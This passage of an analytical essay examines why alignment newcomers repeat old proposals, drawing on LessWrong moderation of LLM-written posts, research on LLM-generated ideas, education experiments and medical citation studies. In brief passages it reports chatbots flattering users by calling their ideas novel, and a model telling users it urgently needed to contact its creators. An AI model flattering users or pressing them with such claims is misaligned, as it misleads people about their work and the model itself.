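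Later that year, Raemon, one of the moderators, gave higher figures in *Raemon's Shortform*, writing that 10 to 20 new users a day were describing themselves as case studies of an "emergent, recursive process" they had discovered while talking to a chatbot. A colleague's table then put the average at about 8 a day over the previous month, up from less than 1. This puzzled Raemon, because the team had about 30 new users to process each morning and seemed to reject more than half of them, and probably more than three quarters, as LLM "slop" (careless machine-written text). Three quarters would be about 22 a day, nearly three times the figure in the table. Raemon thought the impression might mix several kinds of user, and that submissions bunched up when the team put off processing them. The table also left out comments, which added about 80 a month. Another moderator, defending the policy against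 a critic, linked to twelve machine-written posts from the previous twelve hours.

These remarks come from busy people who were counting different things, so they don't form a trend line, but they agree that the volume grew many times over. None of these people separately counted the posts that repeat an old alignment proposal, which is the figure this section needs.

Part of the growth was unrelated to what newcomers knew. One user spent 20 minutes asking several chatbots where to publish this kind of writing, and all of them listed LessWrong. In the newcomer model, the chatbots were raising N, the number of people who arrive, and p, the share who post. Neither change is evidence of how well the field passes on what it knows.

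Eight months after the first report, Raemon was seeing fewer posts about awakened chatbots and more about machine-learning experiments that a person and a chatbot had run together for months. These sounded plausible at a glance, but the writers seldom explained why the experiment should interest anyone, and the moderators disagreed about whether a few were legitimate. Later posts came from users whose chatbot had told them that it urgently needed to speak to its creators. Raemon was "pretty sure" that this wave came from one model, Claude Opus 4.7, partly because some of the users mentioned it. If so, many people sent in the same idea because they were using the same product, and none of the four standard explanations for repetition covers this. The closest is obviousness, but here the model rather than its users readily produced the idea.

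People on the forum tried to advise these authors as well as turn them away. Guidance that circulated there in 2025 told people who believed a chatbot had helped them make a scientific breakthrough to describe the work to a different model that had no part in it, and to decide beforehand how they would react to a bad verdict. They should then state a testable hypothesis, register its predictions and run the experiment. One commenter thought that asking a chatbot "Is this novel?" usually gets a yes. He suggested asking whether there is prior art instead and having the model search for it, because models tend not to report that they found nothing.

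To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose one idea in ten is new, and a chatbot calls 98 per cent of new ideas novel but also 95 per cent of old ones. An idea it calls novel still has only about a 10 per cent chance of being new. Now suppose a search finds the earlier version of 60 per cent of old ideas and wrongly reports one for 5 per cent of new ideas. If the search finds nothing, the chance that the idea is new rises to about 21 per cent. If it finds something, the author can also read what it found.

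One person who read the guidance midway through such a project felt "crushed and humiliated", then half decided that it didn't apply, since the chatbot had only organised the reasoning, not supplied it. Experts didn't answer this person's letters, perhaps because they were getting so many similar ones. The writer eventually saw no way to get a serious reading except to prepare the work for peer review. Reading the objection in plain language had not settled the matter. This fits the learning explanation, although pride and the months already spent on the project may explain it equally well.

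In March 2026 LessWrong replaced its LLM policy. *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* requires authors to put LLM output into marked blocks that name the model, including text that a person wrote and an LLM then substantially revised. LessWrong automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on an LLM detector, and this now applies to established users as well as newcomers. The main argument for the change was that readers take a post as testimony about what its author believes, and LLM-written text isn't anyone's testimony.

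The rule applies only to wording, so an author may take facts, arguments and examples from an LLM without marking them, as long as the author writes the sentences. Neel Nanda, an established researcher, described dictating drafts, having a model tidy them and then editing the result. The detector gave the four posts he listed a score of zero. One reader objected that she cared far more about whether an LLM had supplied the facts than whether it had written the words. For anyone studying reinvention, she is plainly right, because a newcomer can now post an LLM's first idea in good human prose without anyone knowing where it came from.

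The Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, a neighbouring site, tried running posts through a detector and labelling those that looked machine-written, most of which it left up. A daily reader complained that 15 to 20 posts a day, many from new accounts, were making it hard to find anything by a real newcomer. Another user replied that they worked more than 60 hours a week and often had to choose between drafting with a chatbot and not writing at all. The head of the team that runs the site answered that some posts dictated to a model were very good, so moderators would keep judging case by case.

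On both sites, sincere newcomers bear some of the burden. A non-native speaker of English complained to LessWrong that its policy demanded clear writing but discouraged the tool that made it possible. A moderator sympathised but thought exceptions unworkable because judging each case would take too long. According to the standard message attached to Ethoshift's rejected essay, *Why user-side expectations may shape AI coherence more than alignment theory*, people who develop their ideas at length with LLMs and have already had a rejection are "most likely not going to get approved" on philosophy, physics or AI. A form letter like this saves the moderators time, but the author doesn't learn from it who had the idea first or what is wrong with it.

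### What the rejection log can show

The ten rejected posts displayed in LessWrong's *Moderation Log* at one moment in about June 2025 are a convenience sample. Moderators had rejected seven for relying on LLM text, two as "difficult to evaluate", and one because it was not obviously human work. None had either of the labels that concern repetition, but ten posts are too few to show that those labels are rare. Even if a quarter of all rejections carried one, a random sample of ten would include none about 6 per cent of the time.

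Only one of the ten posts opened with AI alignment. The rest included a model of time in three dimensions, an economy based on responsibility, a theory that consciousness resolves the paradoxes of quantum physics, and several symbolic systems that people had built with a chatbot. If these posts are at all typical, most of the log isn't about alignment proposals, and even a complete count of rejections would be almost useless for measuring how often people repeat such proposals.

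The rejected comments were just as mixed. In one, somebody offered the reading list and slides from an AI safety course they had taught at Princeton, so moderators sometimes turn away people who know the literature well. Two others promoted a "reflective" architecture that would develop its own concepts and set its own goals. Their wording was so similar that one person may well have submitted both, so counting them as two newcomers with the same idea could be a mistake.

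A moderator who recognises machine prose in the first paragraph also has no reason to check whether the idea is old. The labels therefore undercount repetition by an unknown amount, and the undercount grows as machine-written posts increase. The best direct testimony comes from a moderator who wrote of one group, in a draft list of common failings in AI posts, that the typical new user isn't saying anything useful that others haven't already said. Someone else who read through the log had a different complaint, that many authors presented an idea they found clever without connecting it to a problem anybody else was trying to solve.

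The log does show that these authors had access to the earlier work. The essays on oracles and shutdown buttons are free and searchable, and many are on the same site as the submission form. Most of the authors were also using a chatbot that could have summarised the basics. They may still have read none of the essays, but the version of the transmission explanation based on paywalls, obscure journals or a lack of introductions doesn't fit their case.

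Publishing the log hasn't clearly helped to spread knowledge of old ideas either. The newcomer who wrote *A letter to the Editor* did what the moderators hoped, reading the rejections during a break from the recommended texts to see what the site would not accept. This reader learned how many posts the moderators had rejected as machine-written. A log of reasons for rejection teaches people the site's rules, but they would need a log of earlier versions of the ideas to learn which ones are old.

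### Machine-generated ideas under test

Experiments with language models can separate factors that are mixed together in forum posts. A researcher can give a model a topic, control which papers it sees, generate as many ideas as the budget allows, and have experts judge the ideas without knowing their source.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) compared a language model's research ideas with those of specialists. The researchers paid 49 specialists in language technology to write one idea each on one of seven topics, including safety. On the same topics, a program retrieved published papers, showed some of them to the model, had it produce 4,000 short ideas per topic, and selected the best to be written up in full. An LLM then put all the proposals into the same style to disguise their origin. The 79 reviewers gave the model's ideas about 5.6 out of 10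 for novelty and the specialists' 4.8. The model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, is long out of date, and so are the scores, but later work still builds on the method.

The model seems to have done better, with two reservations. Most of the specialists had come up with their idea on the spot and considered it about average for them. Ideas that seem novel as proposals may also seem less so once they are carried out. In a 2025 follow-up, the same researchers had 43 specialists spend weeks carrying out ideas from both sources. When reviewers judged the finished projects, scores fell far more for the model's ideas than for the human ones.

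Si and his colleagues compared the 4,000 ideas with one another, using a numerical measure of similarity in meaning, and found that only about 200, or 5 per cent, were not close duplicates of another. The model produced these duplicates even though its prompt included the titles of earlier ideas and an instruction to avoid them.

The 5 per cent is easy to misread, because it depends on how many ideas one asks for. If a source has K equally likely ideas and produces one at random n times, then:

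expected number of different ideas = K × [1 − (1 − 1/K)ⁿ]

Setting K at 200 gives the following.

| Ideas generated | Different ideas expected | Share that are different |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.8 | 98% |
| 100 | 79 | 79% |
| 1,000 | 199 | 20% |
| 4,000 | 200 | 5% |

The source is the same in every row of the table, but it will seem inventive to someone who asks it for ten ideas and repetitive to someone who has to read 4,000. Si's reviewers were in the first position, since each saw only a handful of proposals, and LessWrong's moderators are in the second. An author and a moderator can therefore honestly disagree about whether an idea is fresh. The table would be the same if the source were a crowd of newcomers, so the 5 per cent should be compared with the ideas of 4,000 people who each had one, which nobody has collected, rather than with one person's output over an afternoon.

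The reviewers in 2024 scored novelty as one item on a form. Gupta and Pruthi set a more demanding task in *All That Glitters is Not Novel* (2025). They gave 13 experts 50 machine-generated research proposals and told them to look for papers the proposals might have come from. The experts found that 24 per cent restated an existing method step by step or borrowed substantially from earlier work, without acknowledging it. Gupta and Pruthi checked the matches with the original authors. Automatic tools, including ordinary plagiarism detectors, did badly at finding the same sources because the proposals described existing methods in new words.

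With only 50 proposals, the true share could lie anywhere between about 14 and 37 per cent. The measured share is also a minimum in one respect, because experts can only match a proposal to a paper they know or manage to find. To conclude that models repeat earlier work more than people do, we would need experts to search just as hard for earlier versions of 50 proposals by researchers. McGrath's remark that work on ELK often reinvented existing methods suggests that they would find a fair number. The gap between the two studies does show how much the instructions matter, since reviewers who are asked how novel a proposal seems will miss repetitions that they would catch if asked to find the original.

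*Artificial Hivemind*, another 2025 paper by Jiang and colleagues, reports that different models largely repeat the same things. When 25 models each responded 50 times to a request for a metaphor about time, most answers compared time to a river or a weaver. A newcomer who checks one chatbot's idea with another company's chatbot may mistake agreement for independent confirmation, though both chatbots learned from much the same text.

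People who use these models then come up with more similar ideas themselves. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch reanalysed an experiment in which participants had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among those who used ChatGPT, 94 per cent of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently chose the name "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The participants who worked without it all had different ideas. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on newcomers to alignment, and the effect may not carry over from toys to alignment proposals. If it does, chatbots will raise c, the share of newcomers who think of the common idea, while making the objections to it easier to look up.

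The closest test on alignment itself is still the one involving Anthropic's automated researchers. Surveying the literature seemed to improve their scores but not the variety of their proposals.

### Exposure, recall and recognition

Language models repeat old ideas despite their broad training, but this doesn't rule out poor transmission as the reason people repeat them. Training on a document doesn't guarantee that a model can reproduce its content, especially if the document is obscure. Hibbard's column will have affected a model much less than an argument that hundreds of people have restated. Earlier work prevents a repetition only if somebody comes across it, remembers it, thinks of it at the right moment and notices that it matches the new idea.

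To find where a model fails, a researcher could start with an idea that it generated and that experts matched to an earlier paper. The researcher would describe the idea to the same model in a fresh session and ask for the closest earlier work. If the model names the paper, it had the knowledge available but didn't use it when generating ideas. If it can't, exposure never turned into usable knowledge, and the failure is much more like poor transmission. The 24 per cent in Gupta and Pruthi's study could come from either kind of failure.

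The first kind would be more interesting for the argument about people, because it would show that a system can contain the earlier work and still propose it as new. The remedy would then be a habit of checking for earlier work after each idea, which takes little effort and doesn't require a better archive. Goldstein and Robinson's readers had the opposite problem, since they recognised the match but couldn't find the document.

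It is doubtful how far this applies to people, partly because of how models choose words. They favour likely continuations, and training on human ratings strengthens this tendency because raters prefer text that feels familiar. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang et al., 2025) showed that models still retain much of their variety. Asking a model for several answers, with the probability of each, increased the diversity of its creative writing by a factor of about 1.6 to 2.1. So a model's first answer isn't a fair sample of what it could produce. A person's first idea may not be either, but nobody has shown that the cause is the same.

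Flattery is a second difference, and it affects the newcomer more than the model. When a researcher proposes an old idea to a colleague, the colleague will usually say that it is old. A commenter on Raemon's thread compared chatbot users to the heads of large organisations, who unintentionally reward agreement and gradually lose touch with reality. A chatbot would probably explain the standard objection if asked, but hopeful authors seldom ask.

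Models also have no career to advance and no stake in an idea of their own, so their repetitions can't come from the incentives that Wentworth's critics described. At most, this shows that repetition can happen without those incentives. How much they add to repetition among people remains an open question.

The comparison between newcomers and language models is weakest on the learning explanation, because a chatbot ordinarily starts each conversation with no record of earlier ones. If a thousand people ask it for an alignment proposal, each gets an answer generated without access to the others. One conversation may cover in detail why a proposal fails, and the next may produce the same proposal again. A newcomer who has spent a month on that proposal remembers the work, but only experiments on people can show whether it makes them better at judging the next idea.

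## Experiments on learning by working a problem out first

If the learning explanation is right, a newcomer who reinvents a doomed proposal and finds the flaw should judge the next proposal better than someone who only read about the flaw. But people who reinvent proposals may also be more able to begin with, which could produce the same difference. Education researchers get around this problem by assigning students, at random where they can, either to try a problem before the lesson or to have the lesson first. Their subjects are mostly schoolchildren and undergraduates learning mathematics and science.

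The two main designs use the same ingredients in a different order:

- Instruction first: a teacher explains a concept and shows how to use it, and the students then practise on problems.
- Problem first: the students attempt a problem that nobody has taught them to solve, and usually fail. The teacher then explains the solution.

The learning scientist Manu Kapur developed productive failure, a demanding form of the problem-first design. The teacher picks a problem that students can approach in several ways but will almost certainly not solve, then builds the lesson on their attempts. In pure discovery, by contrast, students work on a problem and no lesson follows. Much of the long dispute about these methods comes from confusing the two.

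### Evidence for trying first

In one of Kapur's tasks, pupils who haven't yet learned about standard deviation see how many goals several footballers scored each season and have to find a way to measure which player is the most consistent. One natural idea is to add up how far each season was from the player's average. For a player with 8, 10 and 12 goals the differences are −2, 0 and 2, and for a player with 2, 10 and 18 they are −8, 0 and 8. Both sets sum to zero, though the second player is far more erratic. The standard formula squares the differences before adding them, which gives 8 for the first player and 128 for the second. Pupils who have seen the unsquared version fail have a reason for the squaring, which pupils who had the lesson first may know only as a step in the procedure.

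In an experiment Daniel Schwartz and Taylor Martin published in 2004, some ninth-grade students tried to invent their own statistical methods, while others learned a method from the teacher and practised it. All of them later took a test with a hard, unfamiliar problem, and for half of each group the test also included a worked example that could help solve it. Among students who got the example, those who had tried to invent methods did better on the problem than those who had been taught one, but among students who didn't get it, they did no better. Trying to invent a method had prepared students to learn from an explanation.

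In a later physics experiment with adolescents, the same laboratory found that explaining the procedures and concepts before students solve problems can undermine their learning of deep structure, making it harder for them to apply the idea elsewhere (Schwartz, Chase and colleagues, 2011, *Practicing versus inventing with contrasting cases*). Students who already have a working formula have little reason to look closely at the cases.

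In 2021 Kapur and Tanmay Sinha, both at ETH Zurich, pooled 166 comparisons from 53 studies. To combine tests with different scales, they expressed each result as an effect size:

effect size = (average score, problem first − average score, instruction first) / standard deviation of the scores

Students who tried the problem first did better at understanding concepts and at transfer to new problems, with a pooled effect of 0.36 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.20 to 0.51). This puts the average student in that group ahead of about 64 per cent of the other group. The two groups did not differ in carrying out procedures (−0.03).

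The effect ranged from 0.37 to 0.58 when the teaching closely followed the productive-failure design, but it was slightly negative (−0.09) among pupils in the second to fifth grades. Results for general skills, such as designing an experiment, also favoured instruction first. Sinha and Kapur scored each study on seven features of productive failure. The effect size rose by 0.0065 with each extra percentage point on that score, so a lesson with 75 per cent of the features would be expected to do about a third of a standard deviation better than one with 25 per cent.

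There are reasons to discount these figures somewhat. Kapur was reviewing his own method, and the search covered only articles that cited at least one of five papers on it. The strictest experiments, in which only the order of the two phases differed, contained on average 32 per cent of the design's features, against 77 per cent for looser classroom studies. The design has therefore been tested most fully in the studies with the weakest controls. Sinha and Kapur also estimate the "true" effect at 0.87 after allowing for publication bias. That is hard to believe, because such an allowance normally lowers an estimate. They used only the statistically significant results, and this method overestimates the effect when the real effect differs between studies.

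*Those who fail productively are all the wiser* (2021), a press release about the meta-analysis, also describes a trial with adults. Students on a university course could attempt extra problems before five key lectures each semester, and about 60 per cent did. Historically, 55 per cent of students pass the course. The success rate was 20 per cent higher among those who tried the problems, which would be 66 per cent if the comparison is with the historical rate. But these students volunteered, so they may have been more likely to pass anyway. Even if the problems taught nobody anything, the overall pass rate would still be 55 per cent if 66 per cent of the volunteers and about 39 per cent of the other students passed.

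### Ramps, golf balls and science-fair posters

The psychologist Jean Piaget held a strong form of the learning explanation. He thought that teaching a child something too early kept the child "from inventing it and consequently from understanding it completely". In the best-known experiment on the other side, *The Equivalence of Learning Paths in Early Science Instruction* (2004), Klahr and Nigam tested whether children who work out a method unaided understand it better.

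Each of 112 children, aged about 8 to 10, had to find out what makes a ball roll further. Each child had two kinds of ball and two ramps whose steepness, length and surface could be changed. The method was to change one thing at a time. A child who compares a golf ball on a steep, smooth, short ramp with a rubber ball on a shallow, rough, long one can't tell which of these differences made one ball roll further.

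Klahr and Nigam randomly assigned the children to two groups. All the children first designed four comparisons, so that the experimenter could see what they already knew. Eight got all four right and counted as experts. In the direct-instruction group, the experimenter then set up good and bad comparisons, asked whether each one would let the child "tell for sure" what mattered, and explained why or why not. The discovery group kept designing their own comparisons, with no explanation or feedback. Everyone then designed four more, and children who got at least three right counted as having mastered the method.

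About a week later, a different experimenter showed each child two flawed posters from a science fair, without knowing which group the child had been in. One poster was about whether holes in a ping-pong ball affect how far it flies, and the other was about whether boys or girls have better memories. The child's score was the number of valid criticisms they made.

| | Direct instruction | Discovery |
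|---|---|---|
| Children, leaving out the experts | 52 | 52 |
| Sound comparisons before, out of 4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Sound comparisons after, out of 4 | 3.1 | 1.5 |
| Children who mastered the method | 40 (77%) | 12 (23%) |
| Poster criticisms by those who mastered it | 12.5 | 13.8 |
| Poster criticisms by those who didn't | 8.2 | 9.1 |
| Poster criticisms, whole group | 11.5 | 10.2 |

More than three times as many children learned the method from the explanation as discovered it themselves, and a week later the two groups were about equally good at criticising other people's experiments. Klahr and Nigam concluded that what children learn matters more than how they learn it. If the same holds in alignment, a newcomer who has grasped an objection from a good article is no worse off than one who spent a year discovering it.

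The first result is very strong. The second is weaker than it looks, because only 12 children mastered the method by discovery. The gap of 1.3 criticisms in their favour is uncertain by about 3 either way, so the experiment might have missed a real advantage of four criticisms for discovery. The children who mastered the method were also not selected at random, and the 12 were probably abler than the 40. The fair comparison is between the whole groups, shown in the last row of the table, which can be worked out from the other figures. It favours instruction by 1.3 criticisms, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

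Kuhn and Dean (2005) objected in the same journal that Klahr and Nigam hadn't reported whether the children kept using the method in situations that called for it. A child may use a strategy when an adult has just asked for it and drop it when left alone. Newcomers to alignment have much the same trouble applying objections they accept. Not all the evidence favours Kuhn and Dean, though. Klahr had reported in an earlier study with Zhe Chen that taught children still did better on a test of experimental design seven months later.

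### Why unguided search teaches so little

Two years after the ramp experiment, Kirschner, Sweller and Clark gave a general reason to expect such results in *Why Minimal Guidance During Instruction Does Not Work* (2006). People can hold only a few new items in mind at once. A beginner searching for a solution has to keep track of the goal, the last step and the possible next ones, which leaves little attention for noticing what the problem has in common with others. Experts don't have this difficulty, because long practice has taught them to see many details as a few familiar patterns. The three accept in their abstract, reproduced in Harvard School of Public Health's *Active learning*, that guidance loses its advantage once learners know enough to guide themselves.

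In *Does Discovery-Based Instruction Enhance Learning?*, Alfieri, Brooks and colleagues (2011) tested the claim on 164 studies and separated guided from unguided work, a distinction that earlier reviews had blurred. In 108 of the studies, learners who worked without guidance or feedback did 0.38 standard deviations worse, on average, than learners who received explicit teaching. In the other 56, learners who had help while they worked did 0.30 standard deviations better, on average, than the comparison groups.

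Unassisted learners trailed people who studied worked examples by the widest margin (0.63). Learners who worked with an equally inexperienced partner also did clearly worse than those who were taught explicitly (0.47). This suggests that newcomers may learn less if they mainly discuss their proposals with one another, although the peers in these studies had no list of known failure modes to consult.

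Among the assisted forms, guided discovery had an effect of 0.50, and asking learners to explain what they were doing had an effect of 0.36. Having learners produce their own rules or answers worked slightly worse than other teaching (−0.15), so the gains did not come from the act of inventing. Assisted learners also did no better than people given worked examples. Alfieri and colleagues found that the disadvantage of unassisted discovery was larger in leading journals (0.67) than in lesser ones (0.24) and disappeared in unpublished work, so the true disadvantage may be smaller than 0.38.

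### The lesson after the attempt

These results look contradictory only if one ignores what happened after the learners' attempts.

| What the learners did | Compared with | Effect on learning |
|---|---|---|
| Worked alone, with no guidance or feedback | Explicit teaching | −0.38 |
| Worked with guidance, or explained their thinking | Other teaching, or none | +0.30 |
| Tried a problem, then had the lesson | Having the lesson, then the problem | +0.36 for understanding and transfer |

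Klahr and Nigam's discovery group belongs in the first row, because nobody explained the method to those children. Kapur's pupils belong in the last row. Both sides can be right, because attempting a problem prepares learners well for an explanation but doesn't work well in place of one.

A more specific idea is that students benefit when the teacher sets the students' failed attempts beside the established solution, so that they learn what their method left out as well as what the right one is. Sinha and Kapur's data give this some support. Fewer than half of the comparisons included a lesson that built on the students' solutions, and those that did had larger effects. But good lessons tend to combine several such features. When Sinha and Kapur put the features into one statistical model, building on students' solutions dropped out, leaving group work, the variety of solutions students produced,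 and discussion during the lesson. Katharina Loibl and Timo Leuders tested the idea more directly. In their experiments, students understood more when the lesson prompted them to explain their own errors than when a teacher presented the material and left them to make the connection. So comparing failed attempts with the right solution does seem to matter, though these studies don't establish that it accounts for most of the benefit.

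Trying to solve a problem first can also hinder learning. TIE Online, a publication for international schools, describes research in which studying a worked solution generally prepared learners better than inventing one. Learners who failed to invent a suitable solution learned less from what followed, and the researchers suspected that some had clung to their own inferior version. Someone who has named a proposal, posted it and defended it in the comments has more reason to cling to it than a pupil who has spent half an hour on a solution.

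If all this carries over to alignment, reinvention teaches people something when the earlier work reaches them afterwards, and often wastes their time when it doesn't. Let q be the share of reinventors who later go through the standard objection with their own proposal in front of them. Using the two pooled effects as rough values, and a newcomer who learned the objection first as the point of comparison:

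average effect of trying first = 0.36 × q − 0.38 × (1 − q)

The gains and losses cancel when q, the share of people who hear the objection afterwards, is about 0.51. The average gain is about 0.29 if nine in ten hear it, and the average loss is about 0.23 if only two in ten do. The two effects were measured in different studies of different people, so the break-even point could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

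The learning and transmission explanations began as rivals, but the classroom evidence makes the learning explanation depend on the transmission explanation. Karnofsky argued for tool AI, got a detailed reply and could compare the two. The newcomers whose first posts LessWrong rejects with a form letter have also attempted the problem, but without getting the lesson that should follow, so the fact that other people learn from failure doesn't justify their wasted months as training.

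The calculation assumes that the newcomer could have learned the objection first. Where no usable account of it exists, reinventing the proposal may be the only way to learn it. Learning this way is slow, but even the discovery group in the ramp experiment improved, from 0.6 sound comparisons to 1.5.

### The distance from a classroom to alignment

Alignment newcomers are adults, but most of the learners in these studies were not. This may not matter much, or may even favour trying first, because in Alfieri and colleagues' data adults lost less from unassisted discovery than adolescents did and gained more from assisted discovery than children did. Experience with the subject is separate from age. Australian Catholic University's *Design and plan learning activities and/or programmes of study*, which draws on Alfieri and colleagues and on a 2016 review of 72 studies, advises that less experienced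 learners benefit most from specific guidance. A machine-learning engineer who is experienced at training models may still be a beginner at predicting how a plan to control one will fail.

These experiments differ from alignment research more in their tasks than in their participants. The lessons lasted hours or days, while Wentworth guessed that newcomers take about five years to start doing useful work. Nearly three quarters of Sinha and Kapur's comparisons were in mathematics and physics, often on a single topic such as variance. Their review also cites a 2020 study suggesting that the advantage of trying a problem first may shrink as the material becomes more complex, and alignment is complex.

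The most awkward difference between these experiments and alignment is that the teacher in the experiments knows the answer. After pupils fail to invent a good measure of consistency, the teacher can show them standard deviation. A newcomer to alignment who proposes rewarding an AI for human approval can learn why that is likely to fail, but nobody can then show them a method that works. They can only compare their attempt with an objection, which may be disputed or, as Hibbard thought of Yudkowsky's, mistaken. Neither meta-analysis measures how much people learn when they get an objection instead of an answer.

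It also matters whether learners can see that they have failed. On the football problem, a pupil who gets zero for every player knows that something is wrong. With the ramps, a badly designed comparison still ends with one ball further away than the other, and the child can go on drawing confident conclusions from it. Sinha and Kapur mention this as a possible reason why instruction first works better for general skills. Alignment proposals on paper are like the ramps. Writing down a plan to confine a superintelligence doesn't test it, and its author may feel surer of it after a month than after a day. Without a critic, a newcomer is like the children in the discovery group, about one in four of whom worked out the method.

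The experiments also tested only whether students understood the correct concept, and sometimes whether they could use it elsewhere. They didn't test the learning explanation's claim that people who have reached a bad idea themselves are quicker to recognise it in another form, for instance by seeing that rewarding happiness has the same flaw as rewarding approval. The science-fair posters come closest, since the children had to find faults in somebody else's plan, and on that task children taught by explanation did about as well as those who learned by discovery.

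### Reading first or thinking first

Alignment researchers have given newcomers different advice about whether to read or propose first, mostly from their own experience. The ARC employee's benchmark for ELK newcomers put reading well before proposing. Karnofsky nearly reverses that order. In a routine he described in 2022, he reads a little, writes down and defends a hypothesis he knows is premature, lists its weaknesses, and reads more to settle them, often changing sides along the way. Because his later reading is aimed at his own attempt, the routine is a one-person version of the problem-first design, except that he has to find the flaws himself.

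In a 2025 guide for people entering interpretability, the study of what happens inside a trained network, Neel Nanda advised spending about a month at most on the basics and then learning mainly through small research projects. This suits interpretability because a newcomer who guesses wrongly about what part of a network does can find out the same afternoon by testing the network. Someone designing a scheme for systems that don't exist yet can't run such a test, so the advice is riskier for them unless a critic points out their mistakes, as in Wentworth's summer exercises.

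Thinking about a problem before reading about it may also help the field, whatever its effect on the person's own learning. Sinha and Kapur found that students who got an invention problem after the lesson applied the formula they had just learned and invented nothing. That is efficient for a pupil, but in a field with no accepted solution, everyone who has read the same introduction may start from the same place, leaving fewer people to check an objection independently. Radford Neal worried about this loss of independent checking when students defer to a mentor.

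Newcomers who spent just an hour writing down their own proposal before starting the standard reading would keep some of that independence. The classroom results suggest that this should also make the reading more useful, if the reading covers their proposal or one much like it. A general survey may not, and readers who don't recognise their own idea in it could miss the objection to it.

A training programme could test whether working a problem out first helps by assigning participants at random. One group would read the known objections and then write a proposal, and the other would write first and read afterwards. Some weeks later, both would look for flaws in proposals they had never seen, and judges who didn't know which group each participant was in would mark the answers. Recruiting enough people would be difficult, because the trial would need about 120 in each group to have an 80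 per cent chance of detecting an advantage of 0.36 standard deviations. Wentworth's summer group had only about a dozen, so several programmes would have to pool their participants over more than one intake.

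## Studies of what researchers read and cite

The classroom experiments suggest that working out a flawed proposal helps newcomers mainly if they learn the standard objection afterwards. According to the transmission explanation, many never learn it, and better access to earlier work would change what they propose. Both claims are hard to test in alignment, where people disagree about whether two proposals are the same. Repetition is easier to count in medicine. Two trials that give the same drug to similar patients and measure the same outcome are clearly repeats, and doctors can look up most published trials in a searchable index.

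### Sixty-four trials of aprotinin

Aprotinin is a drug that reduces bleeding during heart surgery. Between 1987 and 2002, researchers ran 64 randomised trials that recorded whether patients given the drug needed less donated blood. In 2005 Fergusson and colleagues pooled these trials in chronological order, recalculating the overall result as they added each one. The odds ratio settled at 0.25 by the twelfth trial, which appeared in June 1992. If half of all patients need donated blood without the drug, this ratio means about one in five need it with the drug. Some later trials must already have been under way in 1992, but researchers reported another 52 over the next ten years.

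The typical report of an aprotinin trial cited a fifth of the earlier trials. The largest trial had 1,784 patients, 28 times as many as the median trial, yet only 7 of the 44 later reports mentioned it. Testing Treatments' *Aprotinin* reports that the share of earlier trials cited fell over time from 33 to 10 per cent. It blames funders, ethics committees and journals as well as the researchers.

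*The aprotinin saga and the risks of conducting meta-analyses* disputes that the later trials were redundant. It agrees that the first dozen trials had probably settled aprotinin's effect on blood loss, but not its effect on deaths. A later trial called BART found about 50 per cent more deaths among patients on aprotinin than among those on alternative drugs, although earlier pooled analyses had shown no extra risk. A 1998 trial of whether aprotinin increased deaths would therefore not have repeated earlier work.

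The later trials may have had that new question to study, but most of the 52 were too small to answer it. Suppose that 4 per cent of patients die without the drug and 6 per cent with it. In a trial of median size, with 32 patients in each group, the expected number of deaths would be 1.3 without the drug and 1.9 with it, a difference too small to tell from chance. Similarly, an old alignment proposal may be worth another look if the earlier objection dealt with only one of its effects.

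### Two citations, however many trials

Neglect of earlier trials was not peculiar to aprotinin. Robinson and Goodman (2011), in *A systematic examination of the citation of prior research*, took 227 meta-analyses published in 2004, which pooled 1,523 trials between them. Each meta-analysis gave them a list of trials on one subject, so they could check how many of the earlier ones each report had cited:

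prior research citation index = earlier trials cited / earlier trials available

One study of how trial reports cite earlier trials counted only those more than a year older than the report. The median report cited 21 per cent of them. The cited trials contained 24 per cent of the participants in the earlier trials, so authors weren't simply picking out the large ones. Among 1,101 reports with at least five earlier trials to cite, 46 per cent cited one or none.

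The median report cited two earlier trials, no matter how many existed. Two is 40 per cent of five but only 5 per cent of 40, so the index falls as a literature grows even if authors' citation habits don't change. This could also explain the decline for aprotinin, because an author who always cites four trials cites a third of them when there are 12 and a tenth when there are 40.

If authors had a fixed chance of finding each earlier trial, they would cite more trials when there were more to find. Citing two regardless of how many existed looks more like a convention about reference lists than a failure of the index. Kent Anderson, a publisher, drew much the same conclusion in The Scholarly Kitchen (2011). He compared research reports to Kabuki theatre, with a nod to a few predecessors as part of the form, and suggested that authors might have discussed the rest in their funding applications.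 Robinson and Goodman found it implausible that page limits would force anyone down to two citations, and Anderson pointed out that the journal that published their study allowed up to 75 references.

Anderson also reports that some authors wrongly claimed to have run the first trial on their subject, which convention doesn't explain. Those who cited the smallest share of earlier trials made this claim most often. A short reference list is harmless if the author knows the field, but a mistaken claim to be first suggests that the author didn't know about the earlier trials or preferred not to know.

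Readers who commented on Anderson's article gave further reasons for not citing work. One had heard from a respected scientist that researchers must search the literature but "not to search too hard", because they might find that somebody had already done the work. Another defended ignoring a paper one doesn't trust, because explaining the distrust takes a lot of work and citing the paper without comment would mislead people. A third recalled that very basic work stops being cited, as Newton's has in physics, which Merton called "obliteration by incorporation". A missing citation can therefore mean that the author never looked, avoided looking, disbelieved what they found, or thought it too well known to mention. Robinson and Goodman could not tell which of these applied, and Anderson complained that they could have asked the authors.

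Two later findings narrow the possibilities a little. Among 580 trials of heart drugs published between 1982 and 2011, authors were 1.45 times as likely to cite an earlier trial if its results agreed with their own. Unless trials that agree are easier to find, some authors either left out trials they knew about or stopped searching once they had support. There is also limited support for the idea that researchers use earlier work in planning but don't cite it later. *The citation of relevant systematic reviews and randomised trials in published reports* examined trial protocols, the plans that researchers publish beforehand, and found that 41 per cent cited a review or trial that had informed the design.

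Citation has since improved by one measure. *Trends of Randomized Clinical Trials Citing Prior Systematic Reviews, 2007-2021* covers 4,003 trials and reports that the share citing a systematic review (a structured survey of all the evidence on a question) rose from 35.5 per cent in 2007 and 2008 to 71.8 per cent from 2020 onwards. This standard is easier to meet than citing individual trials, because one reference is enough, but someone who reads a good review also learns about dozens of trials.

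The index was available throughout, so access alone can't explain the improvement. New requirements from funders and journals may have helped. In *Researchers ignore past studies when conducting new ones*, Robinson said that some had begun to demand a systematic review, and she wanted ethics boards to check that investigators had done one. For most of the period before that, authors risked little by skipping the search. *Justification of research using systematic reviews continues to be inconsistent*, a 2022 survey of such studies, found that many researchers still did not use reviews to justify new work. These figures don't show whether the number of redundant trials has fallen.

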